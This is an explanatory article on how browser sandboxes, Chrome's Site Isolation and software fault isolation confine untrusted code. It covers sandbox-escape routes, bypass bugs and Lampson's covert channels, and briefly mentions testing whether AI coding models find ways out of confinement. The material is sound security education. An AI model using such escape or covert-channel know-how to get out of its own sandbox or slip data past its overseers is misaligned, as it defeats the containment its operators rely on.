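# How Well Sandboxes and Process Isolation Hold Against Deliberate Attack

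## Untrusted code, boundaries and escapes

A sandbox limits what a running program can read, change or contact. Browsers, phones and cloud servers depend on sandboxes because they constantly run untrusted code, meaning code that may be hostile or that hostile input may take over. One way to build a sandbox is process isolation, which gives each program its own operating-system process and memory. Another is software fault isolation, which works inside a single process by rewriting or checking instructions so that code cannot leave an assigned region of memory.

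Someone may read a newspaper's web page in one browser tab while logged in to a bank in another. The newspaper's page contains an advertisement in a frame, a small page within the page. The advertisement comes from another company's server and includes a JavaScript program that the reader never chose to run. The program needs to draw a picture and react to a click, but it must not be able to read the balance in the other tab, copy the cookie the bank uses to recognise a logged-in customer, or open the tax returns on the disk.

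The operating system provides much of that separation. A process is a running program together with the memory that the operating system has assigned to it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and devices for every process, and it sets up the processor so that instructions in one process cannot touch another's memory. A process that needs to do anything beyond computing in its own memory, such as opening a file, must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Google's Chrome browser runs the code of web pages in restricted renderer processes and leaves files, network and storage to a privileged browser process. Under Chrome's Site Isolation rule, one renderer process holds documents from only one web site, so on a desktop computer the newspaper, the advertisement and the bank each get their own process. According to the *Sandbox FAQ* of Chromium,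 the open-source project behind Chrome, sandboxed processes can freely use only processor time and memory, and an explicit policy controls their access to everything else.

The trouble starts with memory-safety bugs in the browser, much of which is written in C++, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves. In a use-after-free, the browser keeps using a piece of memory after giving it back, when something else may be stored there. In an out-of-bounds write, it writes past the end of the space it reserved. An attacker who controls what data ends up in the wrong place can often run their own machine code with every right the process has, so the advertisement's program is no longer limited to what JavaScript permits.

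Publicly known flaws get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, made up of a year and a serial number. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), published on 3 November for Chrome 157, announced 213 security fixes and gave the severity, type of flaw, component and finder for each CVE number. One critical flaw was a buffer overflow in Dawn, a graphics component, for which Google paid Zhenpeng Lin of depthfirst $10,000. Six days later Google patched CVE-2026-125350, a use-after-free in the code that handles the XML data format, and announced that an exploit for it was already in circulation. That made it a zero-day, a vulnerability that someone exploits while the software's maintainers are unaware of it or have not yet patched it.

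### Accidents and attacks

Years of trouble-free use are good evidence that code is reliable, but not that it is secure. Infobae's *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (2026) credits Arni Hardarson of Neonix Security and an anonymous researcher with reporting the XML flaw, and Hardarson traces the faulty code to a 27-year-old library. (Google's notes give no age, and IBTimes Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) lists Hardarson's report as a separate flaw in the same component.) Saltzer and Schroeder explained in their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, that such errors can last because people doing ordinary work do not try improper ways in, and so do not discover them. They also did not count a feature as protection if it was useful only for preventing mistakes.

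Suppose that one page in a trillion triggers a fault in the browser, and that users load a billion pages a day. The fault will then occur by accident about once in a thousand days, and a reliability engineer could reasonably ignore it. But an attacker who knows of the fault can write a page that triggers it and serve that page to every visitor.

The attacker can also try again. If an attack works one time in a hundred, and failures go unnoticed and don't set the attacker back, then *n* independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 95% at about 300 attempts. A good attacker should do better than this formula predicts, because they can learn from each failure what to change in the next attempt.

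Part of the search for vulnerabilities is now automated. Google's release notes for Chrome 156, *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (20 October 2026), credit Xinyang Ge of Anthropic, "assisted by Claude" (the company's AI model), with finding one critical use-after-free, and OpenAI's Codex Security with finding another critical flaw. The finders reported both flaws to Google, but an attacker can run the same kind of search and keep the results secret.

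### An attacker who is already inside

Browser developers try to remove bugs from the renderer, but they do not count on removing them all. *A new approach to browser security* (Chromium Blog, 2008), the post that introduced Chrome's sandbox, called perfect code almost impossible for a project of that size and noted that a browser spends most of its time handling untrusted input.

Chromium's *Sandbox* lists "Assume sandboxed code is malicious code" among its design principles, and for planning purposes the developers treat a process as compromised almost as soon as it has started. Chromium's *Site Isolation Design Document* describes an attacker who persuades the user to visit a page, uses the page to exploit a vulnerability in the renderer process, and then runs arbitrary code within the sandbox. This assumption is standard in the field, and the question of whether a boundary holds arises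 only once the attacker is running code inside it.

Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) explain in *Site Isolation* that an attacker who controls a renderer process can read anything in its memory. The attacker can also lie to the browser process, for instance by forging a request for another site's cookies or saved passwords. The browser process therefore has to check every such request without relying on information from the renderer.

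The assumption changes what counts as a break-in. Two CVE records from 2026, republished by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, show the difference. Both concern a use-after-free in Chrome that Chromium's team rated High. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9947* (2026) describes running arbitrary code "inside a sandbox", while INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15773* (2026) describes a potential "sandbox escape", in which confined code gains access that the sandbox should deny. Their scores on the usual ten-point severity scale are close, at 8.8 and 9.6, but CVE-2026-9947 only gets an attacker to where the threat model already puts them, inside the sandbox, and CVE-2026-15773 may get them out. An attacker who wants the user's files will usually need both kinds of flaw, used one after the other in an exploit chain.

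A report that attackers exploited a browser flaw does not by itself show that they escaped the sandbox. In February, The Hacker News' *New Chrome Zero-Day (CVE-2026-2441) Under Active Attack* (2026) reported that attackers had used CVE-2026-2441, a use-after-free in Chrome's code for page styles. By September, attackers had also used CVE-2026-87491, an out-of-bounds write in Chrome's JavaScript engine, V8 (Help Net Security, *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*, 2026). The official descriptions of both flaws mention only code running inside the sandbox. Google gave no details of the attacks, so it is unclear whether the attackers had another flaw that let them escape. If they did, they gained much more access. Ade (2019) warned Chrome's programmers in *The Chromium Chronicle #5* that a bug in the browser process, which has no sandbox, can let malicious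 code install programs and read login data and the content of every tab.

The assumption is deliberately pessimistic. An attacker still has to find a way into the renderer, and making that harder benefits users considerably. The assumption only excludes that benefit from assessments of the outer boundary's strength.

### Ways to fail

The advertisement could do harm by reading something outside its boundary, such as the bank balance. It could also change or control something outside, by installing a program or using the bank's cookie to order a transfer. Or it could use so much of the shared processor time and memory that the bank's tab freezes. Saltzer and Schroeder distinguished the same three harms, as unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use, and noted that an intruder can alter information without seeing it.

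A sandbox may be strong against one of these and offer no guarantee against another. Chromium notes that Chrome's sandbox on Windows could limit a renderer's use of processor time, memory and input/output, but currently does not. A page that overuses these resources has not escaped the sandbox.

Harm can also come from an action that the policy allowed. The browser process can grant a confined process exceptions, such as read-only access to files whose names match a pattern. If the pattern happens to match a password file, code can read that file without defeating any defence, and whoever wrote the rule made the mistake. The web also lets pages load images and scripts from other sites, so the advertisement may fetch the bank's logo. In cross-site request forgery, a hostile page makes the user's browser send the bank a request that the bank accepts as the customer's own. The request could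 move money out of the account without breaching any process boundary, and Chromium does not expect Site Isolation to prevent this attack.

Sometimes a sandbox works as designed but still allows access that nobody chose to grant. Windows keeps no usable access permissions for disks in the old FAT format, which many USB sticks use. The Chromium project warns that malicious code in its sandbox can therefore read and write files on those disks if it can guess where they are.

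### What has to work, and what an attacker can reach

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a boundary to hold. For the boundary around the advertisement, it includes the processor, the kernel, the browser process and the code that sets up the sandbox. It excludes the renderer's own code, which the attacker is assumed to control already. Every threat model leaves some attacks out, usually those on the operating system. Reis and colleagues, for example, assume that the operating system keeps processes separate, and they leave attacks on the kernel out of scope. The Chromium project concedes that a bug in Windows can still let malicious code bypass the sandbox and possibly compromise the computer.

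The attack surface is the part of the trusted computing base that confined code can reach. Designers can shrink it without fixing flaws in the kernel. For example, Chrome on Windows blocks renderers from making any system calls handled by win32k.sys, a kernel component that deals with windows and graphics. Renderers therefore cannot call that component directly, even if it still has flaws.

A sandboxed process still has many possible routes of attack. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, lists the messages that processes send one another and the drivers for video, printing, storage and fonts, whose programmers may never have planned for hostile input. Third-party software can add more routes. Some antivirus products inject their own code into other programs, including sandboxed processes, and the Chromium project warns that in the worst case they open a back door to the rest of the machine.

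Moving work out of the renderer has a drawback too, because a privileged process has to take on that work and grows as a result. Network code, for example, cannot run in the renderer because it handles data from every site. Reis and colleagues suggest running such components in separate sandboxed processes. Saltzer and Schroeder's more general rule was to keep protection mechanisms small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line.

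### Lampson's confinement problem

In all of these cases the attacker gains access to something, such as a file, a message or another process's memory. Information can also leak without such access. The classic statement of this problem is Butler Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), which describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The confinement problem is to let the service do its work while preventing it from passing the data to the service's owner. A leak is harder to notice than a wrong answer because it generally leaves the customer no evidence.

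Lampson's list of leaks begins with simple ones, such as a service writing the data to a file in its owner's directory. A service can also encode data in the amount of its bill, which the owner must see. A bill with 1,024 possible values carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. If the system stops one program from writing a file while another is reading it, a program can signal a bit by holding a file open or leaving it alone. The service can also vary its load on the machine, and a program running alongside can measure the slowdown. That signal is noisy, but Lampson pointed out that suitable coding gets the message through reliably as long as the effect is not exactly zero. Even at one bit per second, a 128-bit key leaks in a little over two minutes.

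Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which were not intended to carry information. Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close them, but he thought this quite impractical, since even sharing processor time involves the supervisor, the counterpart of today's kernel. He proposed instead that a confined program may call only programs that are either confined themselves or trusted. The supervisor cannot be confined, so it has to be trusted, an early form of the idea of a trusted computing base. Its designers must then find and block every channel, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. Blocking can mean slowing programs down or generating spurious disk traffic. For customers who could accept some leakage, he suggested the less demanding option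 of limiting how many bits a covert channel can carry.

In the browser, the bank's page leaks information unintentionally, and the advertisement picks it up by measuring timing or other physical effects of the page's work on hardware that both share. Engineers call this a side channel. Transient execution attacks are a modern example. They exploit work that a processor does ahead of time and then discards, and Reis and colleagues stress that these attacks need no bug in the browser.

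### What could count as evidence

Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". They thought it hard to prove that a system meets it, because one would have to show that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. The available evidence addresses narrower questions. A formal proof can establish that code obeys a stated rule on every possible input, but only if the hardware and the rest of the trusted computing base behave as the proof assumes, and attacks on hardware test those assumptions.

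In public hacking contests, skilled people try to break current products before a deadline to win a prize. A contest can show that somebody is able to break a given version, but a product that survives may only have drawn little interest. Bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, give some evidence of how often people find escapes and what a maintainer will pay for one. Vulnerability histories can locate the weak parts of a trusted computing base over many years, but the counts also depend on how hard people looked. Evidence of what attackers do when something valuable is at stake has to come from real incidents, and investigators know only about those that came to light.

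None of these can easily isolate the effect of a single defence. To do that, researchers have to switch the defence on and off while holding everything else constant. Tests on AI models that write and run code can examine whether a confined program finds a way out without a human attacker to guide it.

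## How a browser confines web pages in separate processes

Suppose the advertisement's program has exploited a bug in its renderer process, and the attacker now wants the tax returns on the reader's disk. The attacker's machine code can freely read and change the renderer's memory, but it has to make a system call to open a file. The operating system refuses that call because the browser process gave the renderer almost no rights when starting it.

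The attacker can still send the browser process a message asking for the file. According to Chromium's *Process Model and Site Isolation*, a renderer gets access to a local file only when the user picks that file in a dialog, for example to upload it. Here the user hasn't picked the file, so the browser process refuses the request. Chrome has worked this way since its first release. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) explains that the browser process shows the dialog itself, treats the user's choice as permission, and records which renderer may have which file, so permission to upload one file doesn't give a renderer access to others.

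### Restricting the renderer

When a program tries to open a file, Windows compares the file's access list with the program's token, which records the user and groups the program runs on behalf of. Chrome gives its renderers a restricted token, which makes Windows check twice, with two different lists of groups, and both checks must succeed. Chromium Blog (2008) explained that the second list contains only a null user, to whom nobody ever grants access, so the second check fails for every file.

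The screen, the keyboard and other programs' windows are among the things on Windows that have no access list. Chrome therefore places each renderer in a job object, a Windows mechanism for restricting groups of processes, which stops the renderer from using the clipboard or starting other programs. Programs with windows on the same desktop can send one another messages without any security check, so Chrome runs the renderers on a separate desktop that the user never sees. Windows also ranks processes on five integrity levels and by default stops a process from writing to anything ranked above it. Chrome gives renderers the lowest rank, although the Chromium project calls this "a bit redundant" with the other measures.

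Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes two layers of sandboxing on Linux. The first restricts which resources a renderer can reach. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, a helper program starts the renderer in new namespaces, which are private views of the system, so that it cannot see other processes or access the network directly. The helper then gives it an empty, read-only directory as its entire file system. The second layer protects the kernel with seccomp-BPF, a small filter program that the kernel runs at every system call to block forbidden calls before they reach the code that would carry them out. The drawback is that Chrome's programmers have to list every call that legitimate code might make, including calls from libraries that other people wrote.

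The macOS sandbox works from a written policy. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox* explains that every policy starts by denying everything and then lists exceptions. Applying a policy does not close files that the process already has open, so a process commonly opens whatever it will need before the policy is applied. Chromium Blog (2009) reported that Chrome likewise opened the renderer's message channel before turning the sandbox on.

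### What a compromised renderer can still reach

That channel has to stay open, because without it the renderer could neither fetch a page nor show it. On Windows, Chrome also replaces some system functions inside the renderer with versions that forward the call to the browser process. Chromium's *chrome://sandbox Diagnostics for Windows* gives the example of opening a file in the Windows fonts folder. An attacker can skip the replacement and call Windows directly, but Windows then applies the restricted token and refuses the call. Chromium's developers therefore describe the forwarding as a help for ordinary code, not as a defence. The protection comes from the browser process, which decides whether to carry out, alter or deny each request. But each kind of message needs privileged code to read it, and a mistake in that code may let an attacker escape the sandbox.

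A renderer sends its part of the window to a separate process that combines the parts, because a renderer that assembled the whole window would see what other sites' frames contain. Chrome's graphics process needs to work with the graphics hardware and has looser restrictions than a renderer. In Chrome 75 on Windows, it ran one integrity level higher. An attacker who finds a flaw in how it handles drawing requests can therefore move from the renderer into a process with more access, and try to extend the attack from there.

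Sandboxed code can also reach the kernel. The kernel has to receive a system call before it can refuse it, and even well-behaved pages need some calls to succeed. Chromium's developers see no practical way to block all system service calls from sandboxed code on Windows. Even with win32k.sys blocked, the rest of the kernel has to handle hostile input correctly.

### What the 2008 design would have contained

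Barth and colleagues tested how Chromium divides work between the renderer and the browser process by taking the 129 vulnerabilities patched in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari between July 2007 and July 2008 and asking where each would have been in Chromium. They placed 87 in the renderer and 33 in the browser process, and could not classify the other nine.

Of the 54 vulnerabilities that let an attacker run arbitrary code, 38 (about 70%) would have been in the renderer, where the sandbox would have restricted the attacker's access to the user's files. Eleven would have been in the browser process. Eight of those eleven came from passing unchecked input to a system call. Moving more code into the sandbox would not have helped with these, because some privileged process still has to make the call.

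This measure of security has limits, some of which Barth and colleagues acknowledged. One Firefox entry could stand for 20 or 30 separate bugs, so the three browsers' counts are not comparable. The exercise also assumed that the sandbox works. It showed that most of the dangerous code was inside the sandbox, but not how often an attacker who controlled the renderer would escape.

The 2008 design also deliberately left a large gap. It was meant to stop an attacker from installing programs, recording keystrokes in other programs or stealing files, but not from attacking other web sites. An attacker who took over a renderer could obtain the cookies for every site and read all the passwords stored in the browser.

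Before Chrome's first public release, a flaw in its XML parser let a page pull in content from addresses it should not have been able to read. When the developers tested the flaw, the browser process refused to open a local file, as designed, but it fetched content from another web site because any page is allowed to load things like images from other sites.

### What counts as a site

The renderer itself had to keep web sites apart until Chrome changed this. It enforced the same-origin policy, which lets a script read another page's contents only if both have the same scheme (such as https), full host name and port number. An attacker who controls the renderer can ignore this policy, and the remedy is to run different sites in different processes.

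Giving each origin its own process, the obvious choice, would break existing pages, as Reis and Gribble (2009) explained in *Isolating Web Programs in Modern Browser Architectures*. A page could change its own origin while running by setting the document.domain property. If a page from a.b.c.com and a page from another part of c.com both declared themselves to be from c.com, each page's scripts could read and change the other page's contents. That only works properly if both pages are in the same process.

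Reis and Gribble therefore proposed the site, which is the scheme plus the registrable domain. The registrable domain is a public suffix, such as .com or .co.uk, plus the one name in front of it. A page from https://bar.foo.example.com:8000 thus belongs to the site https://example.com. A page can change its origin through document.domain, but it stays in the same site because document.domain can never take it beyond its registrable domain. Isolating by origin would have caused considerable disruption, since Reis and colleagues put the share of page loads that changed document.domain at up to 13.4%.

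### Separate frames, filtered data and locked processes

Before version 67, released in 2018, Chrome tried to put different sites in different processes but made many exceptions. A frame from another site usually ran in the same process as the page around it. Chrome also usually kept the same process when a user clicked a link to another site, and it reused processes for unrelated sites when too many were open.

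The largest change was moving frames from other sites into separate renderers. Each renderer now holds only its own site's documents, plus placeholders for frames running elsewhere. When a script sends a permitted message to one of those frames, the placeholder passes it to the browser process, which delivers it to the right renderer. Many ordinary features needed rewriting. To find a word in a page, for instance, the browser process must collect results from several renderers without revealing to one frame whether another contains the word. The project took five years and added or changed about 450,000 lines of code.

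Separate processes are not enough on their own, because a page can normally request files from other sites. A hostile page could request the bank's account data as an image. No image would appear, but the data would enter the renderer's memory, where the attacker could read it. To prevent this, Chrome uses Cross-Origin Read Blocking, a filter in the network component that discards such responses before they reach the renderer. It covers HTML, XML and JSON (a common format for sending data to web pages), which no page has a legitimate reason to load from another site as an image or a script.

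Many servers label their files wrongly, so a filter that relied on the labels alone would block 20% of responses and break many pages. Chrome's filter also checks the start of each file to confirm the label, and so blocks less than 1%. If it cannot confirm the label, it generally lets the file through. A bank can avoid this check by sending a header called nosniff, which makes the browser rely on the label alone.

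The browser process also locks each renderer to a site before any of the site's content loads. When a renderer requests cookies, passwords or stored data, the browser process checks the request against its own record of the lock. An uncompromised renderer should not request another site's data, so the browser process can treat such a request as a sign of compromise and shut the renderer down. In some cases Chrome avoids this check by giving the renderer a channel that works for only one site, so the renderer cannot use it to request another site's data.

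### The bank page with a hostile frame

Now suppose the bank's own page, which shows the reader's balance, contains a frame from an advertising company, and the program in that frame exploits a bug in the renderer.

In the old arrangement, the frame and the bank's page shared a process, so the attacker could read the balance from memory. They could also request the bank's cookies from the browser process, which had no basis for denying them because the renderer was displaying the bank's page. The attacker could take over the customer's session without touching the disk, even with the sandbox working as designed.

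With Site Isolation, the frame has its own renderer, which is locked to the advertising company's site and does not have the balance in its memory. If the attacker requests the account data as an image, the network component detects the format and discards the response. If they forge a message from the bank requesting its cookies, the browser process detects that the renderer is locked to a different site and can end it. If they open the bank's page in a new frame, that page runs in the bank's process. The browser process can also block the frame if the bank has forbidden other sites to frame it.

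The attacker still gets any script or image that the bank serves to everyone, such as its logo. If the bank serves a private image, such as a scanned cheque, without using the available headers to protect it, the attacker may get that too.

### Evidence that it helps

Reis and colleagues consider both an attacker who has taken over a renderer and one who can read its memory, for instance through the hardware attack Spectre, but cannot forge messages. Separate processes and filtered data already protect against the attacker who can only read. Protecting against a compromised renderer also requires checks in the browser process, which took longer to build. Chromium therefore dates its defence against Spectre on desktop computers to Chrome 67, but its defence against fully compromised renderers to Chrome 77.

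Compromised renderers are a realistic concern. Chromium's overview of Site Isolation reports 56 potentially exploitable bugs in renderer components across Chrome 69 to 73, and that years of investment in finding and preventing such bugs had not reduced their number.

To estimate the benefit, Reis and colleagues reviewed the security bugs reported in Chrome from 2014 to 2018. They found 94 that let an attacker bypass the same-origin policy and read another site's documents. Site Isolation defeats such bugs by design, because the other site's documents are no longer in the process where the bug occurs. The argument is strong, but it rests on the design rather than on tests of each bug, and Reis and colleagues had built the system.

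They also counted new reports of such bugs. Chrome received nine in the six months before the launch and two in the six months after. If each of the eleven reports had been equally likely to fall in either period, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 7% of the time. The drop is also hard to interpret because Site Isolation does not remove bugs from the renderer, and researchers may have stopped looking for a kind of bug that had become much less valuable.

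### What it costs

There is much better evidence about Site Isolation's overhead, because Google could run an experiment. Over two weeks in October 2018, Reis and colleagues compared equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows with and without Site Isolation. The median number of renderer processes was 4.4 without it and 6.2 with it. Each process had less to do, so the median memory use of a renderer roughly halved, and Chrome's total memory use rose by only 9–13%.

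The effect on speed was mostly small. The share of page changes that required switching processes rose from about 6% to 56%, but Chrome hides much of the delay by starting the new process while it waits for the network and keeping a spare process ready. The time until the first content appeared grew by at most 2.25%. Going back or forward to a page slowed more, because Chrome can often load the page without waiting for the network. At the faster end of the range, these loads took 227 milliseconds instead of 177.

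Some pages add much more overhead than the average. In a laboratory test with a single tab open, one gaming site needed ten renderer processes and 89% more memory. The Chrome team accepted the overhead mainly because the alternatives looked worse. Making the browser's clocks less precise did not reliably stop Spectre, and the changes to the JavaScript compiler slowed some programs by up to 15% without covering every variant.

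### Where it applies

Chrome isolates all sites on Windows, macOS, Linux and ChromeOS, even when memory is short. It sets a soft limit on the number of processes based on the computer's memory, and above that limit it lets pages share a process only if they belong to the same site. In Chromium's example, the limit is 100 and a user has 50 tabs open on each of two sites. Another tab on either site joins an existing process, while a tab on a third site gets a new process, the 101st.

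Because Android phones have less memory to spare, Chrome isolates only some sites on them, and only on phones with at least about 2 GB. It chooses the sites most likely to hold personal data: those where people commonly log in, those where this user has entered a password or logged in through another company's account, and those that request isolation with a particular header. The remaining sites can share unlocked processes, for which the browser process must instead check that the renderer is not requesting an isolated site's data. A small forum that someone reads without logging in may therefore share a process with a hostile frame, though their bank's site should be in a separate one.

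Phones with less memory do not have Site Isolation, and neither does Android WebView, the component that other apps use to show web pages.

Chrome was the first widely used browser to isolate sites in separate processes. Mozilla turned on its own version for all desktop users in Firefox 95, released in December 2021. Apple's Safari is further behind. According to Chromium's documentation, WebKit, the engine Safari uses, does not support Site Isolation. Chrome on iPhones also runs on WebKit, so it lacks the feature too. WebKit's developers are working on it, however. In January 2026, the WebKit ticket *[Site Isolation] Partition Web process cache entries by main frame site* (Vollan, 2026) proposed speeding up page loading on macOS by storing the processes for main pages and frames separately, and the developers have since marked it as fixed. The ticket does not show that Apple has turned Site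 Isolation on for Safari's users.

### Ways around Site Isolation

An attacker in a locked renderer can look for a request that the browser process fails to check. There are many kinds of request, and the attacker can succeed if the code handling just one of them accepts the renderer's claim about which site it is running without checking it. Browser extensions caused such a gap. Some insert scripts into web pages, and Chrome used to let these scripts fetch data from other sites. The requests came from the page's own renderer, so the network component could not distinguish them from an attacker's and had to allow both. Google solved this by making extensions send such requests from their own process.

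Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* marks two other protections as unfinished. One is meant to stop a compromised renderer from sending requests with cookies that a site reserves for its own pages, and the other to stop it from faking a user's click to gain extra abilities, such as opening any number of windows. Google may have closed these gaps since, because parts of the document are out of date. For example, it still lists sandboxed frames, which a page restricts with a special attribute, as sharing a process with their site, although Chrome 127 changed that on desktop computers.

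Another kind of bypass makes the browser process assign a document to the wrong site. The browser process can usually determine the site from the document's address, but some documents have no ordinary address. A blank page takes on the origin of the page that opened it. A blob address refers to data that a page has created in memory, and contains that page's origin. Reis and colleagues describe a bug in which Chrome mishandled blob addresses from documents with an opaque origin, one that matches no other. An attacker could use the bug to get a document into the victim site's renderer. Such a mistake is serious because later checks can't correct it. The renderer is locked to the victim site, so the browser process sends it that site's cookies on request.

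Attackers can also exploit the definition of a site without finding a bug in the isolation itself. If a university runs its payroll at one address under its domain and lets students publish pages at another, the two have different origins but count as one site. A student's page that compromises its renderer may find payroll data in the same process, or request it from the browser process, which allows the request because the renderer is locked to that site. The public suffix list prevents this for some hosting services. For example, it includes appspot.com, so each customer's address under that domain counts as a separate site.

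Administrators can set Chrome to isolate particular origins, and web developers can request this isolation with a header. Chrome now treats pages by default as if they had sent the header. This prevents them from changing document.domain unless their site opts out, which weakens the original reason for isolating by site. But Chromium's developers call the header a hint, not a security guarantee, and Chrome isolates every origin only if users turn that option on.

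Other attacks work without breaking the process boundaries. In the months after the launch, Reis and colleagues counted 14 bugs that let an attacker steal other sites' images or media, which Site Isolation does not protect, and five that revealed information through the timing of events in another process.

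## How software fault isolation confines code within one process

Messages between processes pass through the kernel, which takes time. The delay matters little when a renderer requests an occasional cookie, but it can add up when a program calls a small component, such as a database extension or a font parser, many thousands of times in a short period. Software fault isolation (SFI) avoids most of that delay by keeping the program and the component in the same process.

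Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) introduced the technique in *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*. They gave the untrusted code its own region of the process's memory. The region's size is a power of two, 2ᵏ bytes, and it starts at a multiple of that size, so all its addresses begin with the same bits. Before any write whose address *a* is not known in advance, a modified compiler inserts two instructions that replace the address with

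a′ = (a AND (2ᵏ − 1)) OR base

The AND keeps only the last *k* bits of the address, and the OR puts the region's bits in front of them. For example, a 16 MiB region (*k* = 24) might start at 0x20000000 (0x marks a hexadecimal number). If the target address of a write is 0x7f3412ab, the AND leaves 0x003412ab and the OR turns that into 0x203412ab, which is inside the region.

The program gets no error message. The write lands at an unrelated place in the program's own region, where it may destroy data and make the program crash or give wrong answers. Wahbe and colleagues also built a version that checks whether the address is in the region and stops the program if it isn't. That helps a programmer find the bug, but it takes four instructions instead of two.

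Jumps need the same treatment, because a program that could jump anywhere could run the host's code. The untrusted instructions are kept in a separate region from the data, so the program can't rewrite them. Hostile code might still jump directly to a write instruction and skip the two instructions that correct its address. Wahbe and colleagues prevented this with dedicated registers, which are small storage slots inside the processor that only the inserted instructions can change. The confined code may write to uncertain addresses only through such a register, which already holds an address in the region however the program reaches the write.

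A validator checks these rules when the host loads the code, and rejects any module that might use a dedicated register with a bad address. A faulty compiler, or even one the attacker controls, therefore does not weaken the boundary. The module can leave its region only through a table of jumps to trusted routines, and it cannot modify that table. To make a system call, it must call trusted code in the same process, which checks whether the system call is safe.

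### What confinement costs

Wahbe and colleagues found that confining writes and jumps slowed programs by an average of 4.3% on a DECstation 5000/240 workstation. A call into another region and back took 1.1 microseconds, while sending one byte to another process and back through an operating-system pipe took 205 microseconds.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the program crosses the boundary. Wahbe and colleagues gave the saving, as a share of the running time with separate processes, as

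saving = (1 − r)t_c − h·t_d

where *t_c* is the share of time spent crossing between processes, *t_d* the share spent in untrusted code, *h* the slowdown of that code, and *r* the cost of an SFI crossing divided by that of a process crossing. With the figures above, *r* is about 0.005 and *h* is 0.043. Even if the program spends all its remaining time in untrusted code, SFI is faster once crossings between processes would take more than about 4% of the total. In a test with the POSTGRES database, one query crossed the boundary 1.4 million times. SFI added 5.7% to its running time, against an estimated 31.9% for separate processes.

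These figures were measured with reads unrestricted, so the untrusted code could still read everything in the process. That may be acceptable for a database extension that might contain bugs, but it would not stop an advertisement from reading the user's bank balance if both were in the same process. Confining reads as well raised the average slowdown on the DECstation to 21.8% and the break-even share of crossing time to about 18%.

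### Instructions of varying length

Wahbe and colleagues used processors whose instructions have a fixed length. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, instructions vary in length and can start at any byte. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as different instructions. A hostile programmer could hide a system call inside a harmless-looking number, and a validator that read the code from the beginning would not detect it. Checking the code from every possible starting byte would be infeasible.

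McCamant and Morrisett, in *Evaluating SFI for a CISC Architecture* (2006), solved the problem by dividing the code into aligned bundles of 16 bytes. Their tool pads the code with instructions that do nothing, so that no instruction crosses a bundle boundary. It also clears the last four bits of every computed jump address, which makes the address a multiple of 16. The jump can then land only at the start of a bundle, where a real instruction begins. The tool puts each call at the end of a bundle so that the instruction after the call, where the function returns, starts the next bundle.

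Bundles also make dedicated registers unnecessary, because no jump can land between an address correction and the write that depends on it if both are in the same bundle. This is useful on x86 processors, which had few registers to spare.

McCamant and Morrisett also reduced the correction to one instruction. The first byte of their base address, 0x20000000, contains a single 1 bit, so an AND with 0x20ffffff turns 0x7f3412ab into 0x203412ab without an OR. Addresses without that bit end up in the lowest 16 MiB of memory, which the tool leaves unused for this reason. Programs still ran 21% slower on average in a standard set of tests. Stopping the program at a bad address, instead of redirecting the write, slowed some realistic examples by a further 12% on average.

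Two earlier SFI tools for x86 trusted the compiler to keep the stack pointer, which marks a program's current working storage, inside the program's region. McCamant and Morrisett showed that ordinary C code could move the pointer outside that region and then overwrite memory of the attacker's choice. Their system relies on a validator of about a thousand lines. They supported the validator's method with a machine-checked proof.

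### Native Client

Google brought SFI to web pages with Native Client. In *Native Client*, Yee, Sehr and colleagues (2009) wanted pages to run games and photo editors at nearly the full speed of machine code, without asking users whether they trusted the program's author. Developers compiled their programs with a modified compiler, but the browser ran any module that passed the validator, whatever tool had produced it.

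The validator reads the module's instructions in order, from first to last, and records where each one starts. It rejects the module if any instruction crosses a 32-byte boundary or is forbidden, such as a direct system call. It also checks that every jump to a fixed address leads to a recorded instruction, and that every computed jump comes directly after an instruction that clears the last five bits of the address. The operating system prevents the module from changing its code afterward.

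A module can therefore never execute an instruction that the validator has not checked. Execution can move between instructions in three ways. If it continues in sequence, it reaches the next instruction on the validator's list. If it takes a fixed jump, it reaches an instruction on the list because the validator checked the jump's target. If it takes a computed jump, it reaches an address that is a multiple of 32, where an instruction on the list must begin because no instruction crosses such a boundary.

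Native Client forbids the usual x86 return instruction because it reads its destination from memory, where another thread of the same program could change it between the check and the jump. Modules instead have to load the address into a register, correct it there and then jump.

Native Client confined a program's data accesses with segments, an x86 feature that makes the processor limit the program to one range of memory. Reads and writes therefore needed no extra instructions, but this design worked only for 32-bit programs.

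The module shared its process with a trusted runtime, which allocated memory and passed messages. To call the runtime, the module jumped to a trusted entry point called a trampoline. The trampoline lifted the segment limits and switched to a stack outside the module's reach, so the module's other threads couldn't tamper with the runtime's working data. Separate code, called the springboard, returned control to the module. The runtime had no function for opening a network connection or a file on the user's disk.

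All of this formed the inner sandbox. Each module's process also had an outer sandbox, which restricted its system calls much as Chrome restricts a renderer's. Yee and colleagues considered the inner sandbox robust, but wanted a second barrier in case it failed. The inner sandbox also removed system calls from the kernel's attack surface by keeping the module from making any.

A later journal version of *Native Client* reports an average slowdown of about 5% on a standard set of programs and 12% in the worst case, mostly because the padding made the code larger. The video game Quake ran at practically the same speed with and without the sandbox. An empty call from sandboxed code to the runtime took 156 nanoseconds, slightly longer than the 138 nanoseconds for one of the simplest Linux system calls on the same machine.

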